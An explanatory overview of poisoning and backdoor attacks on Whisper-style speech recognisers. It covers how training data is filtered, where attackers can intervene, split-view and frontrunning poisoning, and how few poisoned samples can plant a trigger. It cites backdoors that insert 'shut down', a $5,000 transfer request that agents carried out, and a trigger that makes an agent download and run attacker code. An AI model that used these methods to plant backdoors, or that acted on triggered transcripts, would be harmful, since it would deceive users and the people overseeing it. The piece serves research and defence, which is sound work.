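# Poisoning and backdoor attacks on Whisper-style speech recognition

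## Speech recognisers, poisoned data and hidden triggers

A speech recogniser is a model that turns recorded speech into text. Captioning tools, dictation software and voice assistants depend on one. Whisper, which OpenAI open-sourced in September 2022, is among the most widely used. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained it on 680,000 hours of web audio paired with the transcripts that came with it, as they describe in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. They filtered the collection, mostly by automatic means, but nobody checked each transcript. Training on plentiful but unchecked labels like these is usually called weak supervision.

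An attacker can poison a model that learns from strangers' data by changing that data so that the trained model does something the attacker wants. Often the aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sound*, planted several backdoors in the smallest Whisper model. In one, the trigger was a car horn and the payload, the text the attacker wants the model to output, was "shut down". The poisoned models still transcribed ordinary commands about as well as before.

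### From sound wave to text

Suppose a warehouse worker takes three seconds to say "do not move the forklift until noon". The microphone records this as a waveform, a list of air-pressure measurements. Whisper uses 16,000 measurements per second, so the sentence becomes 48,000 numbers.

Single measurements carry almost no information about words, so the software first converts the waveform into a spectrogram. It slides a 25-millisecond window along the recording in steps of 10 milliseconds. At each step it measures the energy in each of 80 frequency bands, which are narrower at low frequencies, where human hearing detects finer differences. The result is a kind of picture, with time running across and pitch running up. Three seconds of speech fill about 300 columns. Whisper always works on 30-second stretches, padding shorter recordings with silence, which makes 3,000 columns.

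The encoder, the first half of the network, turns this picture into a sequence of internal vectors. Two small layers merge neighbouring columns and halve their number, leaving 1,500 frames of 20 milliseconds each. Further layers, 4 in the smallest model and 32 in the largest, then revise each frame's vector using all the others. By the end, the vector for a frame within the word "forklift" also reflects the sounds around it.

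The decoder, the second half, writes the transcript one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It predicts each token from the encoded audio and the text so far, and a few special tokens set the language and the task. Because it uses the text so far, the decoder is also a language model, which predicts what people are likely to say next. On the model card of *whisper-large-v3-turbo*, a faster variant, OpenAI warns that Whisper sometimes writes text that nobody spoke. OpenAI suspects that the model mixes predicting a plausible next word with transcribing the actual one.

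Older recognisers divided this work among separate parts. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic hybrid design, in which an acoustic model estimated which speech sounds the recording contained, a pronunciation dictionary linked sounds to words, and a language model scored how likely each word sequence was. Engineers built each part independently, and mistakes in one part carried over into the next. An end-to-end model such as Whisper replaces these parts with a single network that learns directly from pairs of audio and text. Some end-to-end models still use a separate language model when they produce the transcript.

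The move from hybrid to end-to-end systems probably helps a poisoner. In a hybrid system, a language model trained on separate text could still rate a planted phrase as unlikely, whereas an end-to-end model learns both the sound and the wording from the same poisoned pair. Bartolini and colleagues make a similar comparison between Whisper and keyword spotters, simpler systems that pick single commands out of speech. To plant "move forward and stop" in a keyword spotter, an attacker would have to poison "forward" and "stop" separately, but in Whisper one sound can trigger the whole phrase.

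### Counting errors

The standard measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate. It compares the model's output with a correct transcript and counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I), then divides by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the model transcribes the seven-word forklift sentence as "do move the fork lift until noon". It has deleted "not", substituted "fork" for "forklift" and inserted "lift". Three errors over seven words give a rate of about 43%. The rate can exceed 100% because a model can insert any number of words. If the worker says only "stop" and the model writes "stop and then reverse", the three insertions give a rate of 300%.

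The example also shows the measure's main weakness, which is that it ignores how much an error changes the meaning. A harmless space accounts for two of the three errors, while the error that reverses an instruction counts only once. Radford and colleagues criticise the measure for penalising harmless differences, so they standardise spelling and formatting before counting errors. On several datasets this cut the measured rate by up to half. Standardising the text does not make a lost "not" count for more, so an attacker who changes one important word can do real damage with very little effect on the score.

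### Whisper and its descendants in late 2026

Whisper is no longer the most accurate recogniser. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems as of 27 March 2026. On short English recordings, Whisper large-v3 averages a word error rate of 7.44%, against 5.42% for the leader, Cohere Labs Transcribe. Still, 32% of the open models on the leaderboard reuse Whisper's encoder, its architecture or both. Nyra Health made CrisperWhisper by fine-tuning Whisper, which means training the finished model further. Distil-Whisper pairs Whisper's encoder with a newly trained decoder. Mistral AI's Voxtral connects a fine-tuned Whisper encoder to a large language model, which makes it a speech language model.

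Many people also still use the original. In August 2026 the download counter for whisper-large-v3-turbo showed 7.8 million downloads for the previous month, though it is a poor measure of how many people downloaded the model. The program whisper.cpp, which runs Whisper models from C and C++ code, had new releases in June. According to *whisper.cpp 1.9.0 и 1.9.1* (2026), a Russian-language news item, the program now also runs NVIDIA's rival Parakeet.

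In July, OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) pointed customers to two successors but advised those who needed ready-made subtitle files to stay with the hosted Whisper. A month later, OpenAI gave notice that the hosted version, whisper-1, will shut down on 26 February 2027. Copies of the weights that people have already downloaded will keep working. After the shutdown, anyone using Whisper will be running a copy from somewhere other than OpenAI's own service, so knowing where that copy came from will matter more.

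Wrong transcripts do harm even without an attacker. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found such errors in the note-taking software of England's health service. These scribes may not run on Whisper, and a doctor who reads the note can correct it. With software agents, however, there is often no person reading the transcript before the agent acts on it. In the design described in OpenAI's *MCP‑Powered Agentic Voice Framework*, the transcript goes straight to a planning agent that decides which tools to use, so an altered transcript becomes an instruction. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) tested a tampered Whisper that added a request for a $5,000 transfer to one person's transcripts. The four agents tested carried out the request in 47.9% to 82.3% of the cases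 where it had appeared.

### Three attacks that are easy to confuse

A backdoor requires tampering before the model goes into use and a trigger afterwards. The attacker can poison the training data or change the weights directly. The trigger is usually a sound that someone adds, but Krčo and colleagues used the natural voice of a chosen person. Their attacker doesn't have to do anything once the model is in use, because the victim supplies the trigger by speaking.

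Targeted poisoning needs no trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to add a sound to the audio later. Instead, the attacker picks one recording, such as a company's telephone greeting, and plants training examples that push the model towards a wrong transcript of it. The model transcribes other audio normally. However, the attacker must know beforehand which recording will matter.

A universal perturbation is a short sound that makes an untampered model fail in a chosen way on almost any recording, for example by returning an empty transcript. The attacker does not poison the training data, but adjusts the sound against the finished model until it exploits a weakness left by ordinary training. The more familiar adversarial example, by contrast, is computed separately for each recording.

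A backdoor and a universal perturbation can look identical from the outside, because in both cases a strange noise plays and the transcript goes wrong. One way to tell them apart is to play the same noise to a clean copy of the model. If the clean copy also fails, the attack did not need a backdoor. The difference matters for defence because inspecting the training data cannot reveal a perturbation that was never in it.

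### Where an attacker can stand

What an attacker can do depends mostly on which part of the process they can reach.

| Position | Can change | Cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor to web data | The audio and captions they post | Which files the developer collects and keeps, the rest of the data, the training method, the weights |
| Supplier of a fine-tuning set | Every recording and label in the set | The original model, how the victim trains on the set, what other data the victim mixes in |
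| Publisher of a model checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) | The data, the training method and the weights | The victim's audio, and any filter or further training the victim adds |
| Someone who can only play sounds | The audio that reaches the model | The data, the training method, the weights |

The first two positions differ mainly in how much clean data dilutes the poisoned data. An hour of poisoned web audio would have been one of the 680,000 hours used to train the original Whisper, and OpenAI says the current version was trained on more than 5 million hours. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, and OpenAI's model card points to a guide that uses as little as five hours of labelled audio. Bartolini and colleagues imagine a robotics laboratory that downloads a ready-made set of spoken commands, and their own version had 1,700 training examples. The poisoning rate is the share of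 examples the attacker has changed, so a 5% rate in a set that size means 85 clips.

A checkpoint's publisher controls how the model is trained. Krčo and colleagues first used an extra training objective to teach their models to tell speakers apart, then linked one speaker to the payload. A data supplier could contribute the mislabelled clips for the second step, but could not make the victim add the extra objective.

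An attacker who can only play sounds is more capable against Whisper than they may seem, because the weights are public and they can test attacks on a private copy for as long as they like. They can also set off a backdoor that somebody else planted, if they know the trigger. The same person may also do both, as in the laboratory scenario, where the person who poisoned the commands later plays the sound. They might not need to play it, because car horns and reversing alarms go off in warehouses anyway. This suits an attacker who wants to cause confusion, but not one who wants to choose the moment.

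### How researchers score an attack

The success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. A model that produced the payload for every input would score 100%, so researchers also report the false activation rate, the share of inputs without the trigger on which the payload appears. In Krčo and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, a speech language model, the payload appeared on 92.4% of the target speaker's clips, but also on 19.46% of the clips in FLEURS, a collection of other people reading sentences aloud. A backdoor that activates this often without its trigger would soon be noticed.

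The third score is the word error rate on clean speech, which is speech without the trigger. It indicates whether the tampering has damaged the model enough for a user to notice, and it depends heavily on the test recordings. The error rate of Krčo and colleagues' tampered Whisper-medium rose from 3.46% to 4.15% on LibriSpeech's audiobook readings, but from 6.69% to 13.24% on FLEURS. The tampered training also used material from LibriSpeech, so the smaller increase there understates the damage. Bartolini and colleagues compare each poisoned model with one fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, which isolates the poison's effect. Krčo and colleagues compare with the model before any extra training, so their figures also include any effect of the extra training itself.

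These results call for some caution because the test sets are small. The 1.7% false activation rate for that Whisper-medium model comes from three training runs, each tested on 80 clips, so it represents about four false activations in total.

These scores fit backdoors best. Targeted poisoning has no trigger, so a false activation rate has no obvious meaning. Its success rate is the share of attempts in which the one chosen recording yields the chosen text. For a universal perturbation, the nearest equivalent to a false activation rate is how often the untampered model fails in the same way without the sound.

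## How loosely transcribed web audio becomes training data

OpenAI never released Whisper's training data, so outsiders know it mainly from Radford and colleagues' description. The researchers needed far more speech than careful transcribers could supply. A typical academic dataset with checked transcripts held about 1,000 hours, and a project that combined seven existing datasets reached only 5,140 hours.

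Of the 680,000 hours of web audio in Whisper's training set, 117,000 contain speech in 96 languages other than English, with transcripts in the same language. Another 125,000 pair non-English speech with English text, which teaches the model to translate. The remaining 438,000 or so are English speech with English transcripts.

More data helped other languages more than English. Radford and colleagues also trained mid-sized models on samples of the collection. Increasing the training data from 54,000 hours to the full collection lowered the average word error rate from 10.9% to 9.9% in English, and from 36.4% to 29.2% on a multilingual test. Most languages still had under 1,000 hours each, so a poisoned hour in one of them would have had much less clean data to dilute it.

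### Whisper's filters and the faults they target

Radford and colleagues trained Whisper to reproduce web transcripts mostly as written, including punctuation. They didn't repair bad transcripts, so data quality depended on filtering them out. Nobody tested the filters on deliberately planted data, so everything below about poisoning is inferred from how the filters work.

Suppose someone uploads a recording of the sentence "do not move the forklift until noon" with one of two captions. The first caption leaves out "not". The second, "The warehouse is closed today, so go home", is unrelated to the recording.

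The first filter removed transcripts that another speech recogniser had written. Older recognisers often produced text without capitals, commas or question marks, and a model trained on their output would pick up the same limitations. Radford and colleagues therefore discarded transcripts written all in upper case or all in lower case, along with those showing other signs, such as having no commas. Both forged captions would pass if their author typed them normally, because the filter detects signs of machine-written text.

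Next, one classifier identified the spoken language and another identified the written language. A mismatch normally excluded the pair from the transcription data. This check catches a German caption on a Spanish video, but not a false English caption on English speech. If the text was English and the speech apparently wasn't, the pair instead went into the translation data, whether or not the text translated what the speaker had said.

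That exception let through a large mistake. The collection supposedly had 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, more than it had for French, Spanish or Russian. Most of it was English speech that the audio classifier had mistaken for Welsh, paired with English captions. Radford and colleagues noticed because Whisper translated Welsh much worse than they would expect after 9,000 hours of training data. A few mislabeled hours would have barely affected that comparison.

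The third filter removed transcripts that were nearly identical to others, which reduced repetition and automatically generated text. It is the filter most likely to hinder poisoning by accident, since poisoning usually requires many examples that teach the model the same thing. A hundred copies of the warehouse caption would look like duplicates. But the filter compares transcripts with each other, not with the audio, so it wasn't built to catch a single false transcript.

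Radford and colleagues then cut the surviving recordings into 30-second segments, each paired with the part of the transcript that fell within it. This fits the audio to the model's input but doesn't check whether the text is right. If the timings are off, a segment can get words that belong to its neighbour. They also kept some of the segments without speech, to teach the model to recognise silence. If a subtitle file had text at such a moment, such as a closing credit, the segment presumably entered training with that text as its label.

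Finally, they trained an initial model and measured its error rate against the transcripts from each data source. They then inspected sources by hand, starting with large ones with high error rates, and found many partial or badly timed transcripts, plus machine-generated captions that the first filter had missed.

This was the only step that compared the words with the sound, and it could expose a fault like the warehouse caption, where the missing "not" would count as one error in seven words. However, the ranking was by source, so a few false captions among many accurate ones would barely change a source's average, and a small source would be low on the list anyway. The initial model had also learned from the same collection, including the poison. If it had learned to write the planted text, its output would match the false transcripts and make their source look accurate.

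### The speaker-name habit

During development, Whisper models often wrote plausible but almost always wrong names for the people speaking. Many web transcripts include the speaker's name, so the models had learned to supply one, even though 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals who is talking. Radford and colleagues removed this behavior by briefly fine-tuning the models on transcripts without speaker names.

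This is an accidental form of poisoning. Text that nobody spoke appeared in enough labels that the model began to write similar text. A little clean fine-tuning could fix this because the developers could see the wrong names in ordinary output, work out which feature of the transcripts caused them, and select examples without that feature. A planted backdoor may be harder to remove this way because it doesn't affect the output until the trigger is present.

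### "Thanks for watching"

Another error that survived into the released models is producing text for audio that contains no speech. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, gave Whisper large-v3 301,317 recordings without speech, including household noises, animals, artificial noise and plain silence. The correct transcript was always empty, but the model output words or numbers for 40.3% of the files.

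"Thank you" made up 24.76% of the invented transcripts, and "thanks for watching" another 10.32%. "Subtitles by the amara org community", a credit from a subtitling site, made up 0.46%, or roughly 560 files. Barański and colleagues attribute such phrases to training on video transcripts. The subtitle credit is strong evidence for this, because people almost never say it aloud. "Thank you" is weaker evidence, since it is also common in real speech.

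These phrases resemble a backdoor's payload, but particular sounds don't consistently trigger particular phrases. Barański and colleagues shortened or repeated 200 recordings to different lengths. Whisper invented text for 11.6% of them at 10 seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds. The invented text matched what Whisper had written for the original recording in less than a third of cases. Without speech to transcribe, the model seems to produce text that was common in its training data.

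The rate depends heavily on the test. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) found that the same model wrote words on 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise and on 89.9% of 1,168 other non-speech clips. It produced some output, even if only a full stop, for every clip. Barański and colleagues used different recordings and set the model to English, whereas Zolkepli did not specify a language.

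Subtitle credits are relevant to poisoning because these false labels got through Whisper's filters, and the finished model can output recognisable sentences from them. A handful of planted labels might not have the same effect, since the credits may have appeared many thousands of times. Nobody outside OpenAI can count them without the training data.

### Later corpora compare the text with the audio

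Open projects have since rebuilt Whisper's pipeline, so we can see what each filter contributes. *OLMoASR* (2025) started with 3 million hours of English web audio and cut it to 1 million. Ngo, Deitke and colleagues trained small models on differently filtered versions of the data and averaged the word error rates over 14 tests of short recordings.

| Filter added to the language check | Hours left | Word error rate |
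|---|---|---|
| None | 2,010,447 | 37.2% |
| Remove transcripts mostly in upper or lower case | 1,367,506 | 32.4% |
| Remove transcripts with repeated lines | 1,207,676 | 22.7% |
| Remove repeated lines and mostly upper-case text | 1,139,722 | 21.9% |
| Remove repeated lines and text mostly in either case | 944,106 | 22.6% |
| Compare with a machine transcript | 908,923 | 20.7% |

Repeated lines, which can put text and audio out of step, did more damage than missing capitals. Once the repeated lines were gone, also removing lower-case transcripts made the result slightly worse, so Ngo and colleagues kept those transcripts. These gains in ordinary accuracy are little evidence of protection against poisoning, since neither forged caption repeats a line or lacks capitals.

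The filter in the last row is more relevant. Ngo and colleagues compared each uploaded transcript with a machine transcript of the same audio and measured the difference as a word error rate. They rejected whole transcripts above 50% and single segments above 70%. They wanted to remove text that was unrelated to the audio or badly timed, so the filter would probably reject the warehouse caption, which is unrelated. The caption missing "not" differs by about 14% and would pass. A stricter limit wouldn't help much, because machine transcripts also contain errors and the filter would start rejecting accurate captions.

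Peng, Shakeel and colleagues (2025), in *OWSM v4*, instead used an alignment score on YODAS, a large public collection of YouTube audio and subtitles. A model trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC) estimated how likely each possible label was at each short step of audio. An alignment algorithm then took the subtitle as given and found the timing that best fitted those estimates, and the score measures how good that fit is. Words that nobody spoke lower the score because they fit badly wherever the algorithm places them.

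After realignment, Peng and colleagues had 345,000 hours of audio. They kept only utterances whose language label agreed with both the audio and the text, which left 284,000 hours. Then they ranked utterances by alignment score within each language and discarded every long recording that contained one from the lowest tenth. This removed far more than a tenth of the data, leaving 166,000 hours.

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned an earlier model on the data with and without the score filter, then tested it on Common Voice, a collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. Without the filter, the error rate exceeded 100% in nine of eleven languages, often because the model kept repeating a few tokens. Filtering reduced the English error rate to 24.3%.

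The alignment score is the closest of these filters to a poison detector because it tests whether the words are in the audio. But its threshold is relative, so in a very messy collection a planted caption might score better than the worst tenth of the genuine ones. A small change is also hard to detect. If an attacker deletes "not" from "do not move the forklift until noon", the remaining words all still occur in the recording, in the right order. Peng and colleagues didn't test the score against an attacker.

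Developers may also have less reason to use such filters in future. For *YODAS v3*, Chen, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million hours of audio in 147 languages and repeated the experiment in seven of them. In six, the model did best with no score filter. Strict filtering, which dropped the lowest-scoring 30%, raised the Japanese character error rate from 27.7% to 34.5%. English was the exception, but its best filtered result was only 0.6 percentage points better than the unfiltered one.

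Chen and colleagues suspect that YouTube's automatic captions have improved. Subtitles supplied by uploaders make up only 3.7% of the new collection, down from 20% of the previous version, and the rest are automatic captions. This probably gives a poisoner fewer chances to insert false captions, though Chen and colleagues still prefer an uploader's subtitles wherever they exist. It also means that a filter kept for security would now reduce accuracy in most of the languages tested, so a team that judges its data only by error rates would switch it off.

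### When another recogniser writes the labels

A pseudo-label is a transcript that one speech recogniser writes and another learns from. OpenAI tried to filter machine transcripts out of Whisper's original training data, but later added them deliberately. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Whisper large-v3*, that model was trained on 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio and 4 million hours that the previous model, large-v2, had transcribed. Large-v3 makes 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2. The page for the turbo version describes the whole collection only as "labeled data", which obscures that a model wrote the labels for about four fifths of the audio.

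Pseudo-labels can protect against false captions. *Granary* (Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues, 2025) combined about 1.06 million hours of public audio in 25 European languages and used Whisper large-v3 to transcribe most of it, including recordings that already had captions. Such a pipeline would replace both forged captions with Whisper's own transcript of the forklift sentence. But the developer then depends on the teacher, the model that writes the labels. If the teacher makes a systematic mistake, the student learns it as the correct answer.

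Suppose the teacher model receives ten seconds of applause and outputs "thanks for watching". The pipeline stores the two as a training pair, and the student model learns to output that phrase for applause. To limit such errors, Koluguri and colleagues used a speech detector to skip stretches without speech, then rejected transcripts with repeated word sequences, implausibly long words, or too many or too few characters for the length of the audio. They also compiled lists of phrases that Whisper commonly invents in each language, including the French credit "Sous-titrage Société Radio-Canada". About 643,000 hours remained after all the filtering.

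The filtering seems to improve the data. Koluguri and colleagues trained one model on 14,000 hours of their filtered English parliamentary speech and another on 23,500 hours from an earlier pseudo-labelled collection. The models had almost the same average error rates, 12.57% and 12.68% respectively.

Zolkepli argues that such filters hide the fault without fixing it. They delete the examples in which the teacher invented text, but don't replace them with examples that show the right answer, an empty transcript. Speech datasets contain few such examples because their makers usually keep only the parts of recordings where someone is talking. Zolkepli found that large-v3 invented or endlessly repeated text on 54.70% of the clips from AudioSet, a collection of uncut YouTube sound, and on 0.41% of those from GigaSpeech, which draws on podcasts and YouTube but keeps only the speech.

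The gap in the training data is real, but Zolkepli's stronger claim, that student models inherit the tendency to invent text through filtered labels, remains untested. A student that has never seen "thanks for watching" paired with applause has no obvious reason to write that phrase, and might invent other text or none. NVIDIA trained two newer recognisers, Canary-1B-v2 and Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3, on Granary, but Zolkepli tested neither. NVIDIA also added non-speech audio to Canary's training to reduce invented text, so that model's data did include the missing kind of example.

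Large-v3 learned mostly from large-v2's transcripts, so comparing the two is a rough test of whether pseudo-labels pass on errors. In Zolkepli's measurements, large-v2 wrote words for 98.7% of music clips and large-v3 for 97.0%. For other non-speech sounds, the figures were 98.8% and 89.9%. Large-v3 therefore still made the same error, though somewhat less often. This doesn't prove that the pseudo-labels passed it on, because large-v3 also trained on a million hours of web transcripts, which presumably contained subtitle credits too.

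Adding silence to the training data doesn't fully solve the problem either. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper turbo whose developers had added non-speech audio. It produced words for only 9.3% of the non-speech clips, against 80.7% for the original turbo. But when a synthetic voice spoke one of the commonly invented phrases, the Malay version recovered it only 41.1% of the time, against 68.0% for the original. The model had become less likely to write anything, or at least to write those phrases. Zolkepli then fine-tuned large-v3 in 33 ways, each with and without recordings of a voice speaking the phrases. Adding the recordings improved recovery in 32 of the 33 comparisons and reduced invented text on real voice-free audio in 31. The training data apparently needs to include both recordings of the spoken phrases and silent audio with blank transcripts.

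A backdoor in a teacher could reach the student the same way, but only if its trigger occurs in the audio that the teacher transcribes. Ordinary recordings would rarely contain an artificial tone, but some contain car horns. If a horn were the trigger, the teacher would insert "shut down" into transcripts of street scenes without anyone having touched the student's data. Granary's phrase lists work because Whisper's common hallucinations are well known, whereas nobody would think to list an attacker's payload. An alignment score from an unrelated model would be more likely to catch the payload, because it doesn't require knowing the phrase in advance. If the scoring model had the same backdoor, however, it might rate the false label as a perfect match.

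## How poison could enter web-scale speech data, and how much it would take

Research on poisoning usually assumes that the attacker can already change part of the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could place chosen content in a public dataset without guessing which parts of the web its makers will collect.

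### Expired domains and well-timed edits

The first way, split-view poisoning, targets datasets that consist of links. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million image addresses, each with a caption. Hosting the images would be expensive and could raise copyright problems, so everyone who trains on the dataset downloads them from the original websites, sometimes years after the makers compiled the list. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the old addresses. People who download the dataset afterwards get the new images with the old captions.

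Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by buying expired domains for $60. Older datasets were more exposed. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, from 2021, but 6.48% of those in PubFig, a collection of faces from 2010. They also bought some of the domains, logged the requests, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

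Poisoning much less than 0.01% of a dataset can be enough. Carlini and colleagues chose ten target labels, such as "apple", and altered their own copy of LAION-400M. For each label, they took 1,000 captions that mentioned it, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and replaced all the matching images with one unrelated picture. They left the captions unchanged because someone who buys a domain cannot control them. An image model trained on this copy gave the unrelated picture the false label in six of the ten cases.

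The second way, frontrunning, targets sites that volunteers edit, such as Wikipedia. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but training datasets use periodic copies of the whole site. The copying of English Wikipedia starts on the 1st and 20th of each month and goes through the articles in a predictable order at a steady pace, so an attacker can usually estimate to within half an hour when the software will reach a given article. A false edit made just before then stays in the copy even if a volunteer soon removes it from the site.

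Carlini and colleagues used past copying times and 18 months of reverted edits to estimate that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The median for the other languages they checked was 8.2%. They assumed that nobody would block an account vandalising thousands of pages, and they don't expect a real attack to get close to these figures.

Both attacks have fairly simple defences. The makers of a list can publish a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and downloaders can discard anything that doesn't match. The makers of six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned them. But this check also discards files that changed for innocent reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Wikipedia could defend against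 frontrunning by copying its articles in random order, or by holding each copy back until moderators have reviewed the latest edits. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already poisoned a dataset through expired domains and found none.

### Speech collections that consist of links

Split-view poisoning is the better fit for speech. Carlini and colleagues mention VGGSound, a collection of video clips with sound, among the datasets whose makers share links instead of files. Audio collections like this often link to YouTube, which makes the attack harder. YouTube's domain is not about to expire, and a new upload gets a new address, so an uploader can't simply replace the old recording with another. But uploaders can edit their subtitles, so if a project publishes only video links and each user downloads the audio and subtitles separately, the transcript can change after the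 list comes out.

A podcast hosted on its own domain is vulnerable to the original attack, because whoever buys the domain after it lapses can replace the recordings. If the published list already contains the transcripts, the buyer can change only the audio, just as the buyer of a domain in LAION's list can change the images but not the captions. A project that distributes the recordings and transcripts itself, as LibriSpeech does, avoids the problem because every user gets the same files.

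Frontrunning needs a site that volunteers edit and a collection date that outsiders can predict. Some speech data may meet the first condition. For example, volunteers write subtitles on Amara, the site whose credit turns up in Whisper's invented transcripts. But there is no sign that anyone collects speech from Amara on a public timetable. Projects that ask volunteers for recordings are more directly exposed. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2026) points out that a malicious participant can upload bad data to them. Timing doesn't help the attacker there, since the upload has to get past whatever review the project does.

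### When nobody knows what the developer will collect

Neither attack works as designed against a private collection such as Whisper's. OpenAI published no list of links and no collection schedule, and Radford and colleagues don't name the websites. An attacker would have to post captioned recordings before the collection took place and hope that OpenAI included them. A recording posted today can affect only a future model trained on newer data, not the Whisper models people already use.

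Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds of this kind of blind posting for text. Their attacker uses software to post comments on as many web pages as possible. To avoid polluting real sites, they inserted the comments into stored copies of pages and ran those through the filters of an open language-model project. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

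0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data, which is feasible with automated software. Advertisements did not work because their content did not appear in the extracted text.

Speech has no close equivalent of the comment section, since strangers usually can't add words to other people's captions. An attacker would have to upload whole recordings, and there is no comparable estimate of how many would end up in the training data. But each one that did would count for more, because a half-hour video cut into 30-second segments becomes 60 training examples. The developer could also remove all the attacker's videos at once by inspecting their source and rejecting it.

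### 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

How much poison an attacker needs depends on whether the effect of the poison depends on its share of the training data or on its absolute amount. If the share matters, larger datasets are safer, because 0.1% of an enormous dataset is more than most attackers could place. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

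They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each of these eight datasets at random positions. They ran every combination with three random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training, for a total of 72 models.

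A poisoned document began as ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. The attack was meant to make the trained model write gibberish after the trigger too. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, and counted an increase of 50 after the trigger as a success. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

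The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor worked about as well in the larger model, although the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-finished model, Pythia 6.9B, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the new data. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned ones needed.

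The fine-tuning result affects how to interpret the speech experiments, which tend to report poisoning rates. A 5% rate in Bartolini and colleagues' training set would be 85 clips. If speech recognisers behave like Llama, 85 clips might also be enough to poison a set of 100,000, where they would make up less than 0.1% of the data.

The idea that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents is more general than the specific number 250. Gibberish is an easy payload, and Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened the German backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a harder payload, a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a user's computer.

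When 0.1% of the original training text was poisoned and the trigger was a string of rare characters, the largest agent issued the command for 10.5% of the test prompts. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts, which favors the attacker. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, the figure was 1.4%. The exact value means little, because it comes from a single training run and a run with a higher poisoning rate of 0.01% reached only 0.8%. But the number of poisoned documents that suffices for one payload clearly can't be assumed to suffice for every other.

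Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted increasing shares of a language model's training text and found that its performance on clean text worsened roughly as a power of the share. An attacker who just wants to make a model worse must therefore corrupt more data as the dataset grows. For the same reason, a few hundred backdoor examples would be very hard to notice from ordinary accuracy.

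### The same amounts in hours of speech

Whisper's original 680,000 hours of training audio divide into 81.6 million 30-second segments, at 120 per hour. The table converts several amounts of poison into segments and hours.

| Amount of poison | Segments | Hours | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 5% rate, as in some fine-tuning experiments | 4,080,000 | 34,000 | 5% |
| The main rate in Hu and colleagues' experiments | 81,600 | 680 | 0.1% |
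| The share of LAION-400M that $60 could buy | 8,160 | 68 | 0.01% |
| About as much text as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents | 4,200 | 35 | 0.005% |
| One segment for each of the 250 documents | 250 | 2 | 0.0003% |

Almost no one could reach a 5% rate, which would require 34,000 hours of audio. That much audio would take nearly four years to play and is more than six times as much as the combined academic datasets that Radford and colleagues mention. But one person could produce two hours of audio in an afternoon. The risk from strangers' uploads therefore depends heavily on which end of the table is closer to the rate an attack actually needs.

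The last two rows differ because a 30-second segment holds much less text than one of Souly and colleagues' documents. Someone speaking continuously says about 75 words in that time, or roughly 100 tokens, whereas the documents averaged 1,680. Matching their total of 420,000 tokens would take about 4,200 segments. But at 1,500 audio frames each, 250 segments contain 375,000 frames, which is close to 420,000. It isn't obvious which comparison is right. Hu and colleagues' experiment adds to the doubt, because it used 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues used, but nearly the same amount of text, about 500,000 tokens.

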